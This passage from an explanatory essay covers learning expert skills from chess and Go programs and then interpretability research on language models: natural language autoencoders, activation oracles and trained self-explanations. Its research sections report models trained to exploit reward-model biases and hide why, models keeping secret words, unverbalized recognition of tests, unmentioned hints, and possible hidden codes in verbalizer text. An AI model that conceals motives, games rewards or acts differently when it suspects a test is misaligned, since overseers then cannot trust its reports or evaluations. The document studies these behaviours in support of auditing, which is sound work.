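John Roycroft, who knew chess endgames better than almost anyone, tried to learn to win this ending from such a database and described the attempt in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). He had only partial success, even though the database could supply the best moves and the exact distance to the win for any position, and its answers, unlike a Go program's estimates, were never wrong.

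The database gives the number of moves to a win but no plan for getting there. Positions that are 43 and 44 moves from a win may look nothing alike, while the distances for two positions that look almost the same may differ by 20 moves. To play the ending without help, a person needs intermediate goals, such as driving the knight away from its king, and a way to recognise when each has been reached. Nobody could memorise the database instead, because there are about 200 million ways to place the five pieces.

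This suggests that the Go players needed more than the ability to ask questions. Their task was also easier. They could improve by making each opening move slightly better, and they could use the same lesson in many games because standard openings recur. Roycroft needed a method that would work for dozens of moves in a row against a perfect defence.

### Why many skills fit the same moves

A demonstration shows what a player does in the positions that arise, but a skill also includes what the player would do in all the others. A policy is a complete set of these choices, one for each position. Suppose a game had only ten positions, with three legal moves in each, and a learner saw an expert's move in eight of them. The expert's policy could be any of the 3 × 3 = 9 that match those eight moves. In general, with N positions, m moves in each and n positions shown, m^(N−n) policies fit what the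 learner has seen. In Go, nearly every game is new by move 21, and N is so large that a hundred games leave almost all positions unseen.

Learners nevertheless settle on one policy, or at least on a few. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would do it:

```
P(policy | moves seen) ∝ P(moves seen | policy) × P(policy)
```

The last term is how plausible the learner found the policy before seeing the moves. Every policy that fits perfectly gives the observed moves the same probability, so only the last term differs between them. The learner therefore ends up with whichever of these policies seemed most plausible beforehand.

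A professional who sees AlphaGo place a stone in a corner the opponent already holds, much earlier than Go teachers used to recommend, could draw any of three lessons: invade corners early, do so only when the opponent's nearby stones are already strong, or do so only when nothing elsewhere on the board is urgent. A player with traditional habits will probably prefer the narrowest lesson, because it leaves the rest of what they know intact. Wittgenstein's pupil similarly fits the order "+2" to an understanding he already has. A program that players can try on other positions helps, because they can move one stone, run the program again, and rule out two of the three lessons. In the 19 months before Leela Zero, Shin and colleagues write, players discussed AlphaGo's intentions but "could only make guesses about these".

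Strong chess players have the same difficulty. For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (The Gradient, 2022), Derek Metcalf interviewed Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who co-wrote a book about AlphaZero's games. Sadler recalled that Peter Heine Nielsen, who helps world champion Magnus Carlsen prepare for matches, had credited AlphaZero with inspiring a new idea. Nielsen reasoned that because AlphaZero favored one thing, it might favor this too. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play anything like it. He admired the leap, and the idea may well have been good. But if Nielsen had offered it as an account of how AlphaZero plays, it would have been a guess shaped by what a human expert found natural, even though he had studied the games closely.

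Sadler has chess programs play many games from a position while he varies the conditions. From the results he works out, for example, that White has to exchange queens in that position. This is slow, but it gives him demonstrations in the positions where his competing explanations conflict. A published collection of games includes such demonstrations only by luck.

Human teachers often provide such demonstrations without being asked. In an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, some people did a task that involved moving across coloured and plain tiles, while others did it to show a learner how. The learner was unsure about the coloured tiles. People who were showing visited a greater variety of coloured tiles and spent more of their moves on them (87% against 82%). They also revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. These detours took extra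 moves but showed the learner which tiles were safe.

A learner who knows that someone is teaching can also draw stronger conclusions. A teacher would choose different examples to convey "invade early" than to convey "invade only beside strong stones", so the likelihood in Bayes' rule is no longer the same for both policies. AlphaGo's training rewarded it only for winning, so none of its moves were chosen to settle a learner's doubts, and a player who reads its games as lessons will draw conclusions that the moves don't support.

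### When words work better

Words can rule out many policies at once. If a teacher says "triangles are worthless", the learner knows what to do about every triangle, including ones that no demonstration would have shown. The phrase comes from *Show or Tell?* (2020), which describes a game where people taught others the value of coloured shapes. Some teachers could only demonstrate good play, while others could only chat with the learner. The experiment also varied how much of the scene the teacher and learner could both see.

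Demonstrators did much the same whether or not they fully shared the learner's view. Teachers who used words had to change what they said a great deal, and their teaching suffered more when the views differed. When words did work, they gave more precise information. That precision had a drawback, since many teachers who shared a full view with the learner immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned the worthless triangles only later or not at all. Teachers who use words have to infer what the learner is missing, whereas demonstrators find it easy to act well and leave the learner to infer why.

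*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) compared the two methods using simulated agents that invented their own ways of teaching each other. On easy tasks, agents that learned from demonstrations did better than those that learned from messages. As the tasks became harder, the message group improved and the demonstration group got worse. Learning from messages also suffered less when the teacher was not very competent. However, the agents developed their language together during training, so the learner never lacked the vocabulary.

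The two results conflict for a learner who lacks the skill. The harder the skill, the more the learner needs words to choose among the policies that fit a demonstration. But the words for a hard skill tend to make sense only to people who already have some of it. "Exchange queens here" is useful to someone who can already picture the position without queens. A novice could watch instead, since watching requires no shared terms, but would have the same trouble as the beginner watching a cook make a sauce.

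Using the few terms that both sides share partly solves this problem. Go programs' win rates are one example, since anyone can understand that a 40% chance of winning is worse than 60%. People who learn by working beside an expert can also pick up the missing words by pointing at things and asking about them.

Automatically generating fuller explanations has been less successful. A service called DecodeChess turns the output of Stockfish, a leading chess program, into sentences. Sadler told The Gradient that it offers "a very good interesting insight" along with about fifty irrelevant ones. Players who need the service are unlikely to be able to pick out the good one. He said simple tools that flag obvious blunders are enough for very weak players, but nothing comparable exists for strong ones. World championship contenders rely on grandmasters like Nielsen, who study what the programs play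 and turn it into advice that a particular player can remember and use during a game.

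## Reports read from a model's activations: natural language autoencoders

Nielsen had to infer AlphaZero's preferences from its moves. Schut and colleagues found directions in AlphaZero's activations but could not put them into words. With a language model, researchers can train a copy of the model to describe the activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described the work in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

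A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. A text counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the original activation from it. Unlike methods that train a model on labelled examples of its own features, this method needs no correct descriptions to learn from, which matters because nobody knows in advance what a given activation contains.

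### From numbers to text and back

The model under study, called the target, reads a passage. At one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, the researchers copy the activation for a single token (a word or part of a word) and scale it to length 1. The verbalizer is a modified copy of the target. The researchers give it a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers representing a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.

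The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. Its only input is the text. A final step multiplies the reconstructor's activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to produce an estimate of the original activation.

If h is the original activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, training tries to reduce the average squared distance between h and the guess:

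```
loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²
```

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with each step moving its output a little closer to the original activation. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through the text it samples. In the open-source version, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

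Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

```
FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always output this average, whatever the text, would score 0, and one that reproduced every activation exactly would score 1.

Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.2) from the first text and (0.4, 0.6) from the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32. The loss is their average, 0.2, so the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The first text was much more useful to the reconstructor than the second, but the overall score doesn't show this difference. The calculation also doesn't use the meaning of either text.

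Before this training, both models went through a warm start using summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of many passages. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6).

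### A receiver with the model's own abilities

During training, the reconstructor reads the text. It starts as a copy of the target, so it already has everything the target's first layers learned about language, and it trains alongside the verbalizer, so it can adapt to how the verbalizer writes. A high FVE therefore shows that the text is sufficient for a reader of this kind. The reconstructor is like the second robot in the cycling example, which could load the formula and ride because it had the same build as the first. Human overseers lack these advantages, and training never measures what they gain from the text.

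A text can also be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two clauses: the state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause alone might be enough. Someone could then replace the second with a false account of what the state does, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstructor's guess.

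Their point is sound, and results from a closely related method illustrate it. Chalnev independently developed a similar verbalizer and reconstructor, and found that his system's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than his system did.

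Another concern is that the reconstructor may have learned to rely on quirks of the verbalizer it was trained with. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin gave public reconstructors short labels that other methods had written for a model's features, and the resulting vectors almost always matched the features very badly. They called the test unscientific and suspected an error in its design, because a feature is only one component of an activation. A fairer test would use a second reconstructor trained without the verbalizer, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores texts with both kinds of reconstructor.

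*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives more direct evidence that these texts can inform a reader whose abilities match the target's. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They then asked the same model to judge an author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or a writer's native language, using either the document or only NLA descriptions of activations from four to eight random points in it. The model was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of 32 wordings of the question.

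This looks much like tacit knowledge. A writer's age or first language affects which word is likely to come next, so registering it helps a model predict text. But the model does not use all of this information when someone asks it directly. The descriptions apparently made some of it available. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone, so it would have had less to learn from a report of what Qwen3-8B had registered.

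Some of the improvement may also come from the verbalizer's own reasoning about the author. The verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. In that case, the text could be useful without being a faithful report of the target.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss would be just as low if the verbalizer wrote gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE rose. The finished method prevents this with a warm start, which ensures that the verbalizer begins by writing coherent summaries, and a penalty that discourages it from drifting away from that style. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities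 have moved from those it had just after the warm start.

The warm start also makes the texts sound like accounts of thinking, whether or not they are accurate. It trains the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. Opus saw the passage but not the activation, so its summaries were guesses about another model's processing. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but the training does not establish that the texts report Claude's thoughts.

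Even fluent English could hide a code, for example in the order of the snippets or the choice between synonyms. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the texts and measured how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Shortening the text to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, reduced the FVE substantially, but these changes also remove information. The researchers found little sign of a hidden code, though they think enough further training would probably produce one.

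The French translation is the most reassuring of these results for human receivers. If a text still works after translation, the reconstructor must be relying largely on its meaning, which a person can also read. But the text may work simply because it quotes the passage, since the reconstructor can process a quotation much as the target processed the original. The verbalizer's texts are under 500 tokens, shorter than the passages, so it cannot copy everything, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

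To test how well quotation alone works, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each document instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for the Claude NLAs, although the scores come from different models and are not strictly comparable. So an FVE of 0.6 or 0.7 does not by itself show that a text contains any information about the target beyond what the target has just read.

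### Editing a description to change what a model does

Researchers can test a description more directly by editing it and checking whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text for the line break already mentioned rabbits, as if the model had selected the rhyme before starting the second line. Researchers had earlier used other methods to find the same kind of planning in Claude Haiku 3.5.

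The researchers edited this text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction, Δ, from rabbit to mouse. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

```
Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)
new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖
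```

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house", about equally. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but it doesn't prove that the model had a plan. A vector built from text that repeatedly mentions mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the researchers made an edit that didn't mention the answer they wanted. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it nearly always gave an even one. The NLA text mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and applied the difference in the same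 way, odd answers became much more common than when they pushed the activation in a random direction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld think it shows less, because the edit may act like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment does not show whether the state is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a disposition to give certain answers. The model's preference for even numbers also depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

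### A diagnosis that led to the training data

NLAs were most clearly useful when their texts led researchers to look for something they could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the NLA texts referred to Russian long before the model replied. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the texts kept mentioning the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned others.

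The researchers suspected that the training data contained faulty examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

The people reading the NLA's texts were specialists at the company that had trained the model. They could see that the replies were in the wrong language, and they knew enough about training data to guess what might be wrong with it. From the texts, they got the idea that the model was treating its users as native speakers of other languages. The search then tested the guess independently of the NLA. The evidence would have been stronger if a model trained without those examples had not switched languages. An outside reader could have understood the word "Russian" but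 could not have made this diagnosis from it.

### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Companies test models in simulated situations to find out how the models would behave in real ones. This works poorly if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also recognise one without mentioning it, which researchers call unverbalized evaluation awareness.

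Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated an NLA text for each token. A grading model flagged a response if any of its 50 texts referred to a test. The grader flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's own output never mentioned a test. Anthropic puts the share of flagged responses at 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

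Nobody can observe directly whether the model thought it was in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this. They compared tests with real use. They also pushed the model's activations in a direction derived from prompts that described a test. This raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the opposite way lowered it. They then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The measure stayed the same or fell on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

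Šekrst and Geld object that all of these changes would also affect a state that merely registered artificial prompts or a benchmark's formatting. Some of the data support this objection. The grader flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. The texts had correctly identified testing as the topic, but that is different from the model believing that someone was testing it. On SWE-bench Verified, texts sometimes named the benchmark, which a model could recognise as a familiar format without concluding anything about its own situation.

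The measure can also miss suspicion that a model states openly. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, more responses explicitly mentioned a test than the grader flagged from the NLA texts. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, because writing several hundred tokens about every activation takes too much computation. But even at tokens next to an explicit mention, the NLA texts did not refer to a test. The measure is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but the lack of a reference to testing is little evidence that the model did not suspect a test in a particular response.

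### Finding a hidden motive

In the auditing experiment, the researchers gave the texts to a receiver whose success they could score. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The earlier researchers had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which described 52 such biases. They had then trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents claimed that reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

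The receiver was an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and investigate it, but had no information about the experiment. It succeeded if its final report established that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

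In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found NLA texts that connected it with "known reward model biases". The texts helped agents connect odd behaviours they had already noticed, but hardly helped them find more. This fits the idea that a report needs a prepared receiver.

The NLA helped, but agents with one still failed in more than four out of five attempts. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint, so the researchers trained the NLA there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that linked them. Most auditors would lack this guidance, and one who did not know what to look for would have to choose a layer without it or read several. Searching the documents about the invented study directly worked well, and agents that could do so got no benefit from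 the NLA.

### Describing how a model does a task

Most of these findings concern what a model had registered or was about to do. There is less evidence that NLAs can show an overseer how a model performs a skilled task. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the sum before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the sum, and it outweighed the tool's result.

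As far as the check can show, this is a faithful account of where the answer came from, but it does not explain how the model added the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently cannot reveal the algorithms a model uses. Each text describes one layer at one token, while an algorithm usually spans many layers and tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing reports of a skill. They had Qwen3-8B answer almost 5,000 mathematics problems without writing any working, and read its activation just before each answer. A judging model then checked whether any of five NLA texts named a technique that might have produced the answer, such as Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. A plausible technique may not be the one the model used, so this check doesn't show whether the reports are faithful.

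The score improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, although the reconstruction kept improving. How well the texts revealed a book's historical period followed the same pattern. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that as training goes on, details that help rebuild the activation displace details that would help an auditor. If so, training an NLA for longer can make its reports less useful to people.

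The researchers also tested whether a judge could tell from NLA text if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times and then marked a wrong one. They reran the last question without the square to find out whether the hint had made the difference. The judge's success did not improve after the first 100 rounds, or when they gave the NLA activations from many layers. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. On that evidence, NLA texts add little to simulatability.

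### True in theme, false in detail

NLA texts contain many confabulations. The text for the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each checkable claim from a set of texts and compare it with the original passage. They found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Broad claims were right more often than specific ones, and false claims were usually somewhat related to the passage. For example, one text for a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which is a real chronicle of the right dynasty, but the passage did not mention it.

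If false claims didn't help the reconstructor, training should remove them over time. The researchers tested whether they help by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it most, and deleting a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. A claim that names the wrong chronicle but the right dynasty still points the reconstructor towards the right part of the activation space, as Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict. The pattern was also noisy, so a claim's effect on the score doesn't reliably show whether the claim is true.

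The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims which recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading for recurring themes rather than relying on individual details. Anthropic's announcement says its researchers also try to confirm a finding by other methods before they fully trust it.

The evidence for this rule comes from claims about the passage, which anyone can check. The researchers warn that their results don't cover claims about the model's thinking, and the rule may be less reliable there. Repetition filters out details that the verbalizer invents at random, because they are unlikely to recur. But if the verbalizer has learned a general habit, such as describing any puzzling prompt as a test, it could make the same mistake at every token.

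Training can reduce the errors that people can check. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a judging model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the accuracy of checkable claims rose considerably. But when they applied the same reward throughout training, the texts became vague. For a passage about a Korean language award, one text described an "academic event or presentation announcement" at a "likely university setting", which is hard to get wrong. The judge was also instructed neither to reward nor to penalise claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The training therefore did not directly improve these claims, which are the ones an overseer would most want to rely on.

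### Asking questions about an activation

Activation oracles are models that answer questions about activations. A researcher gives the oracle activations from the target and a question, such as whether the target thinks it is being tested. Like the verbalizer, the oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the target, but its training includes questions with known answers.

A question lets the receiver choose the topic, as stating a foil does, but it can also lead the oracle to guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores by up to ten percentage points. They argue that a mention of Russian in an NLA text is better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked about Russian, because the verbalizer's prompt does not suggest the answer. They also could not think of a question that would have led them to the same discovery in the language-switching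 case. An NLA may therefore be more useful to receivers who do not yet know what to ask.

Oracles also have a problem researchers call text inversion. An activation carries a lot of information about the words that produced it, so an oracle can infer roughly what the passage said and answer from that. Its answer may be correct but reveal nothing about the target that a reader of the passage couldn't have guessed. The reconstructor that needed only 12 tokens shows that NLAs have the same weakness.

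Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to correct this through training. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. With this and three smaller changes, the oracles' score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers also became less vague, but the researchers say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

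As with NLAs, agreement between answers is a useful sign that they are correct. In one test, the target gave hints about a secret word but would not reveal it. The oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept a word only if at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but they had to discard about four-fifths of the cases.

Models with a secret word are convenient for such tests because the researchers know the answer. NLAs can often find the word too. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had a verbalizer describe how the activations of a model with a secret word differed from those of the original model. They recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

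Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's own activations made it worse at reading that model. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret while giving hints about it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. All the oracles were less accurate on copies trained to refuse requests for the word, and the differences between them were smaller.

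A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's activations, so the oracle had not lost the information. When the researchers removed the effects of training from some of its middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answers. They also trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the other oracle did the reverse. An oracle may learn to ignore a word that is present in every training example because the word never helps to tell one correct answer from another.

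This result is worrying for auditors, who would want to find motives that are always present in a model. But it may not apply to every activation reader. In the auditing experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the model they were investigating, and the hidden motive still appeared in some of the NLA's texts.

Oracles have also done poorly at detecting evaluation awareness. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, while rarely mentioning tests in its reasoning. They used activations from before the symbol appeared to predict whether it would. They measured success as the chance that a method would rank a response with the symbol above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best oracle method had a median of 0.632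 across four sets of prompts, and on one set it did no better than guessing. The same model could reach 0.580 with its special training switched off.

The symbol is an imperfect label, because the model used it mainly for prompts that looked like exam questions and rarely for prompts that tested its safety. But it provides information about each response that does not depend on the reader's description, and the checks on Opus 4.6 had no such information. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs on it.

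## Reports that models are trained to give about themselves

An ordinary language model will explain its answers on request, but its training does little to make the explanations match what it computed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a model's internals to obtain true explanations for training, then trained a copy of the model to state the results in words. They also trained other models to describe the original model, to test whether a model can report on itself better than other models can.

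### Questions with known answers

Some of the questions were about what a feature of the target responds to. A feature is a direction v in the model's activations, and its activity at a token is v · h, where h is the activation at that token. If a feature is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The features came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models have labelled features after reading passages that activate them. The explainer received the direction in place of a word, as the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder does, and learned to write the label.

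Other questions were about which parts of the target's computation affect its answer. For example, the target completed "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers then used activation patching, replacing the target's activation at one token, in one block of layers, with the activation from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether and how the answer changed. The explainer had to predict this result from the sentence, the location and the substituted activation.

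The remaining questions were about hints. The target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", with the letter chosen at random. The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and if so, what the new answer would be. Earlier studies had found that models often don't mention such hints in their written reasoning, even when the hint determines their answer.

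The receivers of these reports were mostly programs. GPT-4.1-mini compared each feature description with the Neuronpedia label. Another language model, the simulator, read a description and predicted how active the feature would be at each token of a passage:

```
score = correlation, across tokens, between the real activity v · h
        and the activity predicted from the description
```

The simulator could already read English and had been trained on this kind of prediction, so the score measures simulatability for one small part of the target. For patching and hints, the researchers compared the explainer's answer with what the target had done. They did not ask people to use the reports for anything.

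### A model compared with other explainers

Li and colleagues trained explainers on single features, then tested them on features left out of training and on whole activations, which mix many features and have no reference labels. Both scores below are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with labels | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
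| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable than the target but described it less well. On whole activations, it and Qwen3-8B did worse than copying the label of the most similar feature. Training also took less data when the explainer matched the target. With 0.8% of the labelled features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own. This is a practical advantage because labels are expensive to make.

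However, the earlier Llama was as good at describing the target as the target was at describing itself. Li and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that models explain themselves better than other models explain them. For features, this holds only when the other models are not close relatives of the target. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions agreed with the labels 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the target itself and 34% for Llama-3.1-8B.

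An explainer's performance seems to depend on how similar its activations are to the target's. On the same text, the average similarity to Llama-3.1-8B was 97% for the earlier Llama, 85% for the instruction-following version, 21% for the larger Llama and about zero for Qwen3-8B. Models of different sizes also need a conversion between their activations. When the larger Llama started with a random conversion, it scored 63.9 on labels and 12.6 on whole activations. The figures in the table are for a conversion that the researchers had first trained to line up the two models' activations.

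On the other two tasks, the only outside explainer came from a different model family. After training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the results of patching its own activations 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen3-8B without training. On the hint task, the corresponding figures were 83%, 58% and 9%. Llama-3.1-8B was the weaker explainer overall, but it also predicted itself better than Qwen3-8B predicted it, by about seven points on each task.

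These advantages may have little to do with reading internal states. When the researchers withheld the substituted activation from Qwen3-8B during training and testing, its score on patching fell only from 64% to 60%, still above Llama's score with the activation. On the hint questions, a copy of the target could work out most of the answer by trying the question without the hint. It would then be reporting what it would do, which is useful but doesn't require inspecting how it does so.

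Even so, training corrected a serious fault in the reports about hints. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer on about two thirds of the test questions, but before training the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Anyone who believed those predictions would have concluded that hints had little effect on its answers.

The feature reports depend on labels that are often wrong. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor labels and 11% to the judge. One feature was labelled as technical terms about computation, but it was active on phrases like "rather than", and the explainer had correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. The explainer can evidently learn to describe features correctly despite scattered errors in the labels, but it would probably learn any mistake that the labelling method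 made consistently.

### Is this introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this kind of advantage follows from the models' architecture. A model processes everything in its own format, so a copy can use the target's activations immediately, while a different model must first learn to convert them. On this view, the result is no more evidence of introspection than being able to read one's own handwriting is. They make the argument briefly and did not test it, but it would predict the results for the related Llamas and for the trained conversion.

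Li and colleagues would dispute little of this, since they also attribute the differences to similar activations. They define privileged access as an advantage in accuracy and say their method isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the explainer while the target stays fixed. Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access, which they define as using information about the internal state that the input alone does not provide. But they also require "second-order computation", in which the report comes from a representation about another internal state.

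They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. If interventions always enlarge activations, the rule will detect them reliably, but it would still be a simple trigger that does not represent the state as a state. Every layer of a language model takes internal states as its input, so depending on an internal state is not enough to represent it as one.

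Singh and colleagues re-examined other studies that used models without special training in self-report. In one, a model sees sentences with labels calculated from its own activations, then predicts the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers did at least as well when given only the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

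They also revisited an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which models had to say whether someone had injected a concept into their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could often do this, with few false alarms. The researchers then added trials that left the activations alone but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Both models often reported these as injections too. Even when the models could choose a separate answer for manipulation through the text, they failed to tell the two apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

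This is good evidence against treating such detections as introspection, but it is weaker evidence about trained reports. Singh and colleagues think it likely that training could teach models to distinguish the two kinds of trial. If it did, they would ask whether the training had revealed a general ability or installed a mechanism for that one task.

### What a receiver can ignore

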